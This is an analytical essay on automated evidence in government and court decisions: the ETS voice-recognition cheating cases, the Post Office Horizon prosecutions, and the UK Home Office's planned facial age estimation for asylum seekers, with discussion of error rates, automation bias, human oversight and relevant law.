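Many foreign students in Britain had to pass an English test to get or extend a visa. In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast footage of stand-ins taking speaking tests for candidates at two test centres, and of staff reading out answers to multiple-choice questions. ETS, the American company that owned the tests, then searched its recordings for stand-ins, whom the Home Office called "proxies". Its software looked for the same voice in tests taken under different names.

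The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reconstructs what happened next. The software flagged 88% of about 66,000 tests, including some taken abroad. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently, and ETS rejected the match if there was any doubt. This removed 42% of the matches, so the listeners were clearly doing more than approving the software's results. ETS then compared the results with the overall pattern at each test centre and changed some of them. For the tests taken in Britain, it reported:

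| Result | Tests | Share | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | 58% | Revoked the visa where it could confirm the person's identity |
| Questionable | 22,476 | 39% | Required a new test and an interview before extending the visa |
| Cleared | 2,222 | 4% | Nothing |

ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before, and it ran no pilot and had no control group. Five civil servants visited the company in 2014 to see the process, but none had expertise in the technology. For two years, the Home Office revoked visas without an expert opinion on how often the results were wrong.

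When experts did give opinions, they disagreed. An expert commissioned by the National Union of Students in 2015 thought the software could be wrong in 1% to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. He suggested that up to 2,000 people might be victims of an error, which is roughly 6% (20% × 30%) of the number of invalid tests. The Home Office's expert started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a similar ETS test. He concluded in 2016 that the listeners must have reduced it to well below 1%, or fewer than about 350 people. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

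How much the disagreement matters depends on how many candidates cheated. Police recovered a spreadsheet from Universal Training Centre, one of the centres in the BBC film, on which 145 of 795 tests had a second name in brackets, apparently the proxy's. That puts the base rate at 18% or more. Assume that the voice check caught 80% of the cheats, which is a guess. The chance that a flagged candidate had cheated would then be:

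| Truthful candidates flagged | If 18% cheated | If 75% cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 85% | 99% |
| 6% | 75% | 98% |
| 20% | 47% | 92% |

On most of these assumptions, a flagged candidate had probably cheated. The exception, in the bottom row, is plausible. Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the software and the listeners make mistakes independently, but two people who sound alike enough to confuse the software may well confuse a listener too. The combined rate could then be much closer to 20% than to 6%.

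The listeners also couldn't detect a proxy's recording stored under the wrong candidate's name, because the voice really would be a proxy's and they would confirm the match. At a centre with many proxies, a recording mistakenly stored under a truthful candidate's name would quite likely be a proxy's.

The National Audit Office found other reasons for caution. One hundred people with supposedly invalid speaking tests had scored below the level required for study, an unlikely result if they had hired proxies to take the test for them. The Home Office had not investigated such anomalies. But 92% of the invalid tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, which is difficult to explain without a lot of cheating. The auditors concluded that cheating had been widespread and that nobody could say precisely how many innocent people the Home Office had accused.

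### Two tribunals, two conclusions

The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in Britain, considered this evidence in two leading cases and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both decisions depended partly on the difference between an evidential burden and a legal burden. A party meets the evidential burden by producing enough evidence to require an answer from the other side. It meets the legal burden only if the tribunal, after hearing all the evidence, finds the allegation more likely true than not.

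In the Upper Tribunal's *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Home Office met the evidential burden but not the legal one. The judges found that its general evidence suffered from "multiple frailties". Free Movement's *Tribunal rejects Home Office fraud allegation in ETS case* (2016) reports that the Home Office's two witnesses were unimpressive, and the National Audit Office records the judges' criticism that the witnesses lacked the expertise to assess the voice recognition process. According to Richmond Chambers, the tribunal called ETS's refusal to supply the appellants' recordings "mildly astonishing". Given these weaknesses, the appellants' testimony decided the case. The judges believed both men and declared them "clear winners".

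Later in 2016, an appellant known as MA lost because the tribunal did not believe his testimony, even though the government's general evidence had looked very weak a few months earlier. The judges added that someone with good English might still have reasons to cheat, so fluency at the hearing did not prove innocence.

By the time the Upper Tribunal decided *DK and RK* (2022), the Home Office had much better evidence. Juries had convicted people who ran the test centres, and experts had estimated the share of false positives at about 1%, or possibly 3%. Both appellants had obtained the recordings from ETS, and neither claimed to recognise their own voice. The judges called the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove fraud if nothing credible contradicted it, and dismissed both appeals.

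The tribunal used the convictions in line with Bayes' rule, although it did no calculation. It said that the general evidence of fraud could not prove any individual case but did change the starting point. An allegation that a respectable centre had faked a test would normally need a lot of proof, but the same allegation needed less at what the judges called "fraud factories". This reasoning is sound as long as the general evidence is separate from the individual result, and some of it may not have been. ETS had adjusted results to fit the pattern at each centre, and its lists suggest that it called 462 more tests invalid than its listeners had confirmed. For those candidates, the centre's reputation may have counted twice, first in ETS's result and again in the tribunal's starting point.

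Once DK and RK agreed that the voices on the recordings weren't theirs, they had to argue that someone had attached the wrong recording to their names, because they could no longer claim that the software had confused two similar voices. Peter Sommer, a professor who gave evidence for DK, pointed out that the files no longer carried the data linking them to the original recordings. The tribunal answered that he had identified possible errors but no actual ones.

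This answer is less convincing than the rest of the judgment. Without those data, an error would be hard to find, and the National Audit Office describes students who struggled to get their original files. The judges also relied on the size and worldwide reputation of ETS, which had not given evidence itself. Protecting its reputation gives a company a reason to keep accurate records, but also a reason not to search too hard for errors in them. The tribunal was more convincing when it asked why anyone would replace an honest candidate's answers with a proxy's if the candidate hadn't paid for it.

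Testimony mattered much less this time, though the judges examined it closely. RK's first speaking score was too low for her visa, and the Home Office later received a better result from a second test in her name. She said she had never taken that test and knew nothing about it. A misfiled recording can't explain why a stranger would sit a test for her and send in the result, so her denial was very hard to believe whatever the software's error rate.

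DK's case depended more heavily on the voice match. The judges disbelieved him partly because he was vague about why he had travelled across London to Watford, and because he remembered ten or twelve candidates in the room when the records showed 27. But he was describing a day more than eight years earlier, and the refugees in Herlihy, Scragg and Turner's study often changed peripheral details over much shorter periods. His claim to have noticed nothing wrong was a better reason for doubt, if most of the other candidates had used proxies. But the Home Office's figure for that session, 20 out of 27, may itself have come from the voice recognition results.

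The judges insisted that the burden of proving dishonesty stays with the Home Office throughout, so an appellant never has to prove innocence. This corrects a common description of the earlier ruling, repeated by the National Audit Office, as requiring candidates to prove their innocence. In practice, the difference may be small, because the tribunal also said that "mere assertions of ignorance or honesty" were very unlikely to outweigh the documents, and a truthful victim of a filing error may have nothing else to offer.

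The tribunal in *DK and RK* expressly declined to call the voice evidence conclusive, but the Home Office later went further. In one appeal, it argued that under the ruling an appellant who didn't recognise the voice could only allege a filing mix-up, and that this defence was bound to fail. Its own representative accepted at the hearing that this mischaracterised the ruling, as a later Upper Tribunal decision records. Some appellants have since put forward a "hidden room" theory, in which honest candidates could sit a test without noticing that others were cheating on a large scale. This is meant to answer the strongest point against DK, that he must have seen the cheating.

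### Horizon and the presumption about computers

English criminal courts have trusted computer evidence that defendants disputed. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, and when it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Many said that they had taken nothing and that the software must be wrong. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, some of them brought by other prosecutors. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

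A rule of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed burdensome for ordinary records, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. That presumption is sensible for an undisputed till receipt, but it left subpostmasters, who had no access to the software, to find a reason to doubt it, while the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known faults.

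The presumption that a computer was working correctly does not formally change who has to prove guilt, but it can have a similar effect. If the only evidence of theft is a shortfall on a screen, a jury that presumes the screen is right has little left to decide. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how to reform the rule for software-generated evidence. It is difficult to write a test that would have exposed the faults in the Post Office's Horizon system without requiring an expert witness for every text message and breathalyser reading.

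### Who was heard, and who had to prove what

The caveats differed less than the conditions in which people could answer the output:

| Case | When an official heard the person | Could the person examine the output? | Who had to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | After the arrest | Not before the arrest | Police needed probable cause to arrest |
| English tests | Usually after the Home Office had acted | Later, if ETS supplied the recording | The Home Office had to prove dishonesty |
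| Horizon | Before and during the trial | Hardly at all | Prosecutors had to prove guilt, with help from the presumption |

A high standard of proof at trial did little for people whom police arrested by mistake, because they were harmed before any trial. The AI Incident Database records that Christopher Gatlin spent over 16 months in jail in Missouri after a facial recognition match, until prosecutors dropped the charges. No court had to be sure of his guilt during that time. In facial recognition cases, a person's account is most useful before police get a warrant, when a phone call to an employer might settle the matter.

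The students often had to wait much longer for a hearing. Some could appeal only after leaving Britain, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this was unfair and that a fair appeal had to include oral testimony. By March 2019, tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals from people with invalid or questionable results. Excluding appeals that neither side won, the appellants had won about 40%. Many won on other grounds, such as having a British child, so this figure does not measure the voice check's error rate. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. It found that the appellant had proved their innocence in 17% of them and that the government had failed to prove cheating in another 57%.

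Seventeen per cent of 385 is about 65 people, nearly a fifth of the 350 errors that the Home Office's expert had allowed for among all the invalid results. The two figures don't contradict each other, because innocent people may be more likely to appeal and tribunals sometimes believe false testimony. But they gave the Home Office good reason to look for more mistakes, and the National Audit Office found no evidence that it had done so.

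A hearing also helps only if the person could say or produce something that would count in their favour. One student told the auditors that the Home Office had placed his test in Leicester, when he had bank records showing that he was in London that day. Officials replied that the records proved nothing, because a proxy could have taken the test for him. An alibi could clear Williams because he was accused of being in a particular place, but the student was accused of being absent from his test, so proof that he was elsewhere fitted the accusation, even though it also exposed an error in the file.

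## Procedures meant to keep the official's judgement independent

Robert Williams and the students accused of cheating could not properly answer an output until officials had acted on it. The British Home Office could still avoid this with its next tool, facial age estimation, which uses a photograph to estimate how old a person is. The department is testing the software in 2026 and plans to use it at the border from 2027, on asylum seekers who say they are children but whose age an officer doubts. According to its public guide to the plan, *Facial age estimation* (2026), officers will make every decision and will use the estimate to "test their judgement". An officer can only test a judgement she has already formed, so the estimate can serve this purpose only if the procedure has her assess the person's age before she sees it.

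### The decision at the border

Under the Home Office's staff guidance, *Assessing age* (2025), an immigration officer may treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult because of how they look and behave only if this "very strongly" suggests that they are "significantly over 18" and there is little or no evidence for the age they give. A senior officer must then meet the person and independently reach the same conclusion. If either officer has doubts, they must treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority. Its social workers may then carry out a longer assessment, called Merton-compliant after the court case that set standards for it.

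The Home Office set the threshold high, without naming an age, because appearance is a poor guide to how old someone is. If someone could be anywhere between about 16 and 20, officers must not decide their age on appearance and demeanour alone.

Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. If the officers wrongly treat Yonas as an adult, he may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and the Home Office could detain him. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, points out that he would also lose safeguards in his asylum claim, such as an interview with a responsible adult present. He couldn't appeal against the age decision and would have to seek judicial review. If the officers wrongly treat a man of 25 as a child, he may live or study with children.

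The government announced its plan in July 2025 and at first hoped to have the software fully in use during 2026. EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age* reprints a statement by the minister Angela Eagle, who said the software could help officers who don't accept the age someone gives, or who are unsure whether the person is over 18. The estimate can test the judgement of an officer who has rejected Yonas's account, but an officer who is unsure has not yet formed a judgement, and the existing rule already tells her to treat him as a child. If an estimate of 21 convinces her that he is an adult, it has in effect lowered the threshold for treating him as one, even though she made the decision herself.

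### What an error of 2.5 years means

The Home Office says even the best systems have an error margin of around 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18. POST, the research office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, takes this to be the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age.

Assume that the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and are too high as often as too low. The standard deviation is then:

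2.5 × √(π / 2) ≈ 3.1 years

The software must be at least three years too high to estimate a person of exactly 17 at 20 or over, which happens about 17% of the time. For a person of exactly 19, it need only be one year too high, which happens about 37% of the time. An estimate of 20 or over therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, compared with the 7 assumed earlier for a contradiction from the German dialect software. An officer who thought Yonas equally likely to be 17 or 19 should now put the chance that he is 19 at 69%, which is not a very strong suggestion that he is significantly over 18.

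If the officer sees an estimate of exactly 20, the ratio is only 1.5. The figure of 2.2 is an average that includes much higher estimates, which are stronger evidence.

The phrase "error margin" could also mislead the officer. Opinion pollsters usually use it to mean a range that contains 95% of errors. If 95% of the software's errors were within 2.5 years, an estimate of 20 or over would have a ratio of about 23. POST's reading of the phrase as the mean absolute error is more likely to be right, because the Home Office describes that measure elsewhere in the guide as a margin of error in years. But an officer who assumed the pollsters' meaning would give the estimate about ten times too much weight on this scale.

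The software is better at separating people whose ages are further apart. If its errors are the same size at 25 as at 17, about 94% of 25-year-olds will get an estimate of 20 or over, making that result about 5.6 times as likely for them as for 17-year-olds. Officers also find these cases easier.

### What the tests found

The assumption that the errors are unbiased seems too generous. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025 that tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. The best supplier's algorithm tended to overestimate minors' ages, and on average it estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was twice its average error for other groups. For girls under 18 from the region, the average error was 4.6 years. The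 supplier may or may not be Cognitec, the German company that won the Home Office contract in May 2026.

These findings reduce the weight that an estimate deserves:

| Assumption about the software | 17-year-olds estimated at 20 or over | 19-year-olds estimated at 20 or over | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error 2.5 years, no bias | 17% | 37% | 2.2 |
| Same spread, but 1.5 years too high on average | 32% | 56% | 1.8 |
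| Average error 4.6 years, no bias | 30% | 43% | 1.4 |

The 1.5 years in the middle row is a guess, since the published account gives only the direction of the bias.

Lighthouse Reports also analysed test results that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in April 2026 for Cognitec's software. On webcam photos from the US border, the software estimated more than two thirds of 16-year-olds to be adults. On better photos from immigration offices, it did so for more than a third. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, no more than half of 16-year-olds could come out as adults, so the software must have systematically overestimated ages in the border photos.

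The errors also depended on where people were born. In all the datasets, the software estimated that more than half of West African 16-year-olds were over 18, compared with fewer than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds. People from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in British age disputes in 2025, while Europeans made up less than 2%.

The border results may better indicate how the software would perform in Britain. The leaked evaluation included about 500 people photographed when officials first encountered them, and found these pictures "routinely worse" than photos taken of the same people months later. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the poor estimates came mainly from the pictures or from the physical condition of people who had just finished a hard journey.

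The Home Office could compensate by using a higher threshold, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Fewer children would then count as adults, but more adults would count as children. Lighthouse Reports found that a higher threshold also increases the relative gap between groups. West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be misclassified with a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a cut-off of 24. West African children may still be much safer with the higher cut-off, because the risks for both groups may be much smaller even though the ratio between them is larger. The wider relative gap is therefore not a good argument for the lower cut-off.

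In Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, Cognitec says that all the algorithms in the NIST tests show such differences, and that its own algorithm's bias is low compared with that of others of similar accuracy. This comparison does not make an estimate of Yonas's age any more reliable, though it may be a good reason to choose Cognitec over its competitors.

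The public learned about the evaluation only from the leak. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, the Home Office refused to release it, claiming officials needed a "safe space" for debate. The department had also disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age estimation days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects the department did so because the members would have been "quite damning". The Home Office told him their expertise was too specialised.

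The Home Office has commissioned an independent review of its test and trial reports from the National Physical Laboratory. Biometric Update's *Ingenium begins two-year UK gov't contract for biometric testing and assurance* describes a £3 million contract for further independent testing of biometric algorithms, including those for age assessment. The testing is to report differences by age, sex and ethnicity where possible. The contract runs from September 2026 to September 2028, so officers may start using the software well before the testing ends. It covers the testing of algorithms, and a good algorithm could still lead to bad decisions if officers gave its estimates too much weight.

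### How often officers are wrong without the software

The best argument for the software is that officers already make many mistakes. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that they judged 1,885 people to be adults between July and December 2025. Later assessments found that 326 of these people, or 17%, were children, and another 377 cases were still pending. The real error rate is probably higher, because some pending cases will turn out to involve children and many other people never had a full assessment. But social workers can also misjudge age.

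The chief inspector of borders and immigration examined a sample of initial age decisions from 2023–24. According to Jha, local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. EIN gives 38 rather than 29, which may include undecided cases. 22 is a large share of either total, but people who look young are probably more likely to get a second assessment, so the sample can't provide an error rate for all decisions to treat someone as an adult.

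Inspectors saw some careful interviews, but also adversarial questioning and decisions about age that relied on generic physical features. Some officers focused on the person's credibility, which should play no part in the initial decision. The inspectors called it "obtuse and vexing" to deny, on the grounds that these decisions are opinions nobody can check, that the Home Office gets some of them wrong. They wanted both sides to accept that some migrants lie about their age.

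The software might catch some of the officers' mistakes. Suppose that 17% of the people whom officers judge to be adults are really 17, and that the software's errors are unbiased and unrelated to the officers' errors. The value of an estimate then depends on how old the others are:

| Actual age of the adults | Chance that the person is 17 after an estimate of 20 or over | Chance that the person is 17 after an estimate under 20 |
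|---|---|---|
| 19 | 8% | 21% |
| 25 | 4% | 75% |

An estimate under 20 is a strong reason to reconsider if most of the adults are about 25, but it adds little to what the officers already knew if most are 19.

Both rows are probably optimistic. Officers and software look at the same face, and hunger or exhaustion may make it look older to both. The guidance warns officers that a long journey can have this effect. The leaked evaluation suggested that stress-related ageing also affects the software, although the evaluators couldn't test this systematically. If Yonas looks older for this reason, an estimate of 22 would mostly repeat the officer's mistake.

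### Judging before seeing the estimate

The Home Office could require an officer to record her own judgement before the software shows its estimate. Experiments suggest this would reduce over-reliance on the software. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it before giving their own view.

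In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested 199 people on choices about nutrition made with advice from an AI. Some versions of the system made participants think before using the advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These versions reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but participants liked them less.

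Making a judgement before seeing the automated output also has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have been reluctant to reconsider an answer they had already committed to.

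For Yonas, the seriousness of this drawback depends on the estimate. If the software estimates his age at 21, the officer does little harm by giving the estimate too little weight, because it deserves little. But if she has already written "adult" and the software estimates his age at 16, the same reluctance could stop her from correcting a serious mistake. Judging first therefore works better with a rule about what happens after a low estimate.

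Recording the officer's judgement before they see the estimate would also let the Home Office see how often officers changed their minds, in which direction, and whether later assessments proved them right. Without such a record, it would have to rely on officers' memories of their earlier views.

The department has not committed to a particular order. According to the WIRED story *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers' Faces for Age Checks*, the department didn't answer questions about how it plans to use the software in practice. UK Visas and Immigration's *Assessing age for asylum applicants* (2011), the web page that lists changes to the officers' guidance, mentions no rules for the software in its summary of the June 2026 update.

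### A second officer

An independent second officer can be a strong safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that each officer wrongly judges 20% of 17-year-olds to be significantly over 18. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if both see an age estimate of 21 before deciding, and this raises each officer's chance of being wrong to 40%, they will both be wrong 16% of the time. The form would still carry two signatures in those cases, even though the same estimate had misled both officers.

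In a 2006 experiment on how outside information affects expert judgement, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a well-known case of mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer declared a match. The experiment was tiny and the misleading information was dramatic, but the result is a good reason to keep the estimate from at least one officer until both have decided.

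The existing guidance requires the second officer to have at least as much information as the first. If the Home Office counts the estimate as information about Yonas, it may have to show the estimate to both officers. An exception would be easy to write and would fit the rule's aim better, since the second officer is there to give an independent opinion.

The same guidance gives a good reason not to treat the software as another assessor. The second officer must assess Yonas in person, because "different lighting, exposure, camera quality" and production methods can change how old someone looks in a photograph. She must also talk to him or watch him with other people. The software has only the photograph, so its estimate would not meet the standard the Home Office sets for a human second opinion.

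### Reasons, replies and training

Having to justify a decision can make people more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students in a flight simulator accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of automation bias. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) suggests that accountability works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know.

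The Home Office announced that the software would help to "crack down on fake claims" by people posing as children. A border officer who expects her managers to share that aim may find it easier to defend accepting a high age estimate than rejecting one. Her written reasons would be more useful if they had to include what she thought before seeing the estimate and what, if anything, changed her mind.

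The right to reply is weak here because of what the software measures. Karim could at least mention his mother's origins, but Yonas can't explain why the software estimated his age as 21 from his face. He might object to the lighting if he is shown the photo. His account of when he started school could be much better evidence, but officers base the initial decision mainly on his appearance and demeanour.

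If officers treat someone as an adult, they must send him a letter explaining that he can ask a local authority for an age assessment. This helps some people, since later assessments identified 326 children, but only after officials had treated them as adults. A child who doesn't understand the letter may never ask for an assessment.

The local authority's assessment may not be fully independent either. In its reply to the inspectors, the Home Office (2025) said it had begun to share its initial age decision reports with local authorities more routinely. If a report contains the estimate, the social workers who are supposed to correct the officers' mistakes will see the same number as the officers. The Home Office could avoid this by withholding the estimate until the social workers have reached their own conclusion.

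The Home Office also told the inspectors that all staff who make initial age decisions had received the training it uses in Kent, but its formal evaluation of that training was still at an early stage. Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, people who experienced an aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always thoroughly enough. Officers would probably learn more from practising on photos of 16-year-olds whom the software had estimated to be 22 than from being told that the software can make mistakes.

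### When the officer and the software disagree

The Home Office says it will always treat people as children when their age is uncertain. It hasn't explained whether a low estimate counts as uncertainty if both officers feel sure. Its rule on social workers could be a model. If a social worker who is present thinks Yonas is a child, officers must give that view significant weight, and according to the guidance, it is "highly unlikely" that they could then confidently judge him to be significantly over 18.

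Under a similar rule for the software, an estimate below a fixed age would prevent officers from deciding that the person is an adult and send the case to the local authority. A higher estimate would have no effect. The software could then correct officers who wrongly think a child is an adult, without giving unsure officers a reason to treat someone as an adult. It would also be easy to check whether officers had followed the rule.

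Such a rule would mean more work for local authorities and place more adults with children. If the cut-off were 20 and the errors unbiased, about 6% of 25-year-olds and 63% of 19-year-olds would get an estimate low enough to block an adult decision. The rule would also protect West African children less often than others if the algorithm were biased and gave them fewer low estimates, though a high estimate couldn't be used against them.

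If officers remain free to choose whether to follow the estimate, they may do so mostly when it confirms their suspicions, a form of selective adherence. They won't run the software on people they are satisfied are children, so most of the people it assesses will be those an officer already doubts. An estimate that is too high will then often seem to confirm the officer's doubt.

### Whether human oversight makes weak tools acceptable

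Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion or meaningful human input. Green argues that people generally can't provide this oversight, because they struggle to recognise which outputs are wrong. The policies nevertheless reassure the public and so legitimise tools that governments might otherwise have had to defend or abandon. They also make it easier to blame the official who failed to correct a mistake than the agency that bought the tool.

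The British debate partly fits this description. When Lighthouse Reports presented evidence of bias, the Home Office replied that the tool "does not replace or overrule human judgement". That doesn't answer the criticism, since an estimate can mislead an officer without overruling them. According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, a coalition of refugee and children's organisations wants any estimate to remain advisory and never to be the sole or determinative basis for deciding that someone is an adult, which the government had already promised. The coalition also calls for independent validation and transparent testing before use, which would restrict the government more.

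Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification and evidence before officials approved the tool. For age estimation, the Home Office could run a trial in which some officers see the estimate and others don't, and compare their decisions with later full assessments. Social workers who don't know the estimate would have to assess everyone in the trial, including people who accepted the officers' decision.

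One reply to Green is that oversight may fail because of bad working conditions, not because people are generally incapable of it. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An immigration officer, for example, has the power to disregard an age estimate, but she lacks relevant information if she doesn't know how often the software overestimates the age of Eritrean boys. The list is useful, but it doesn't show that an agency could meet all four conditions at a busy port.

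Another reply is that rejecting a flawed tool leaves the decisions to officers who also make mistakes. This has some force, given the hundreds of children they treated as adults in six months. But Green's proposal would allow the tool if a trial showed that officers made better decisions with it. Human Rights Watch goes further in *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) and wants the government to scrap the plan. That position is easier to defend if the software mostly repeats officers' mistakes than if it catches them, but nobody has published a test of this.

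Human involvement can also have value apart from accuracy. Yonas can ask an officer to listen to him, and a court can ask the officer for her reasons. These are arguments for keeping officers, which the Home Office intends to do anyway, but they do little to support giving them the software.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output (automation bias). Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

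Awareness is a modest requirement, and it didn't prevent Skitka's students from making errors in the flight simulator. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in migration, border control and asylum cases.

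These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including tools that help authorities examine asylum applications and assess the reliability of evidence. This description probably covers Germany's dialect software. But the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the authorities changed those systems significantly, so the duties may take effect later for that software.

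The AI Act doesn't bind the British border authorities. According to POST, no single law governs facial age estimation in the UK. Data protection, human rights and equality law cover parts of it, and the Equality Act 2010 may apply if the software performs worse for certain groups. The photographs generally don't get the extra protection that data protection law gives to biometric data used for identification, because the software estimates age without identifying anyone.

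Under British data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. People subject to a significant decision of this kind have a right to information about it, and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

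Two officers who meet Yonas and decide against him would almost certainly count as meaningful human involvement, so these safeguards probably wouldn't apply. Jha similarly argues that calling the tool "assistive" takes it outside most rules for high-risk AI. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling looked at how strongly a decision-maker draws on a score, but British courts don't have to follow this later European judgment, though they may consider it.

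Yonas could still go to court to challenge the decision about him. In *R (BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy on people who appear significantly over 18. Jha explains that the court held that people should deal with the risk of mistakes by challenging individual decisions rather than the whole policy. To argue that the officers had merely followed the software, Yonas's lawyer would need to know what they thought before they saw the estimate. Only a rule requiring officers to write down their view beforehand would reliably provide that evidence.
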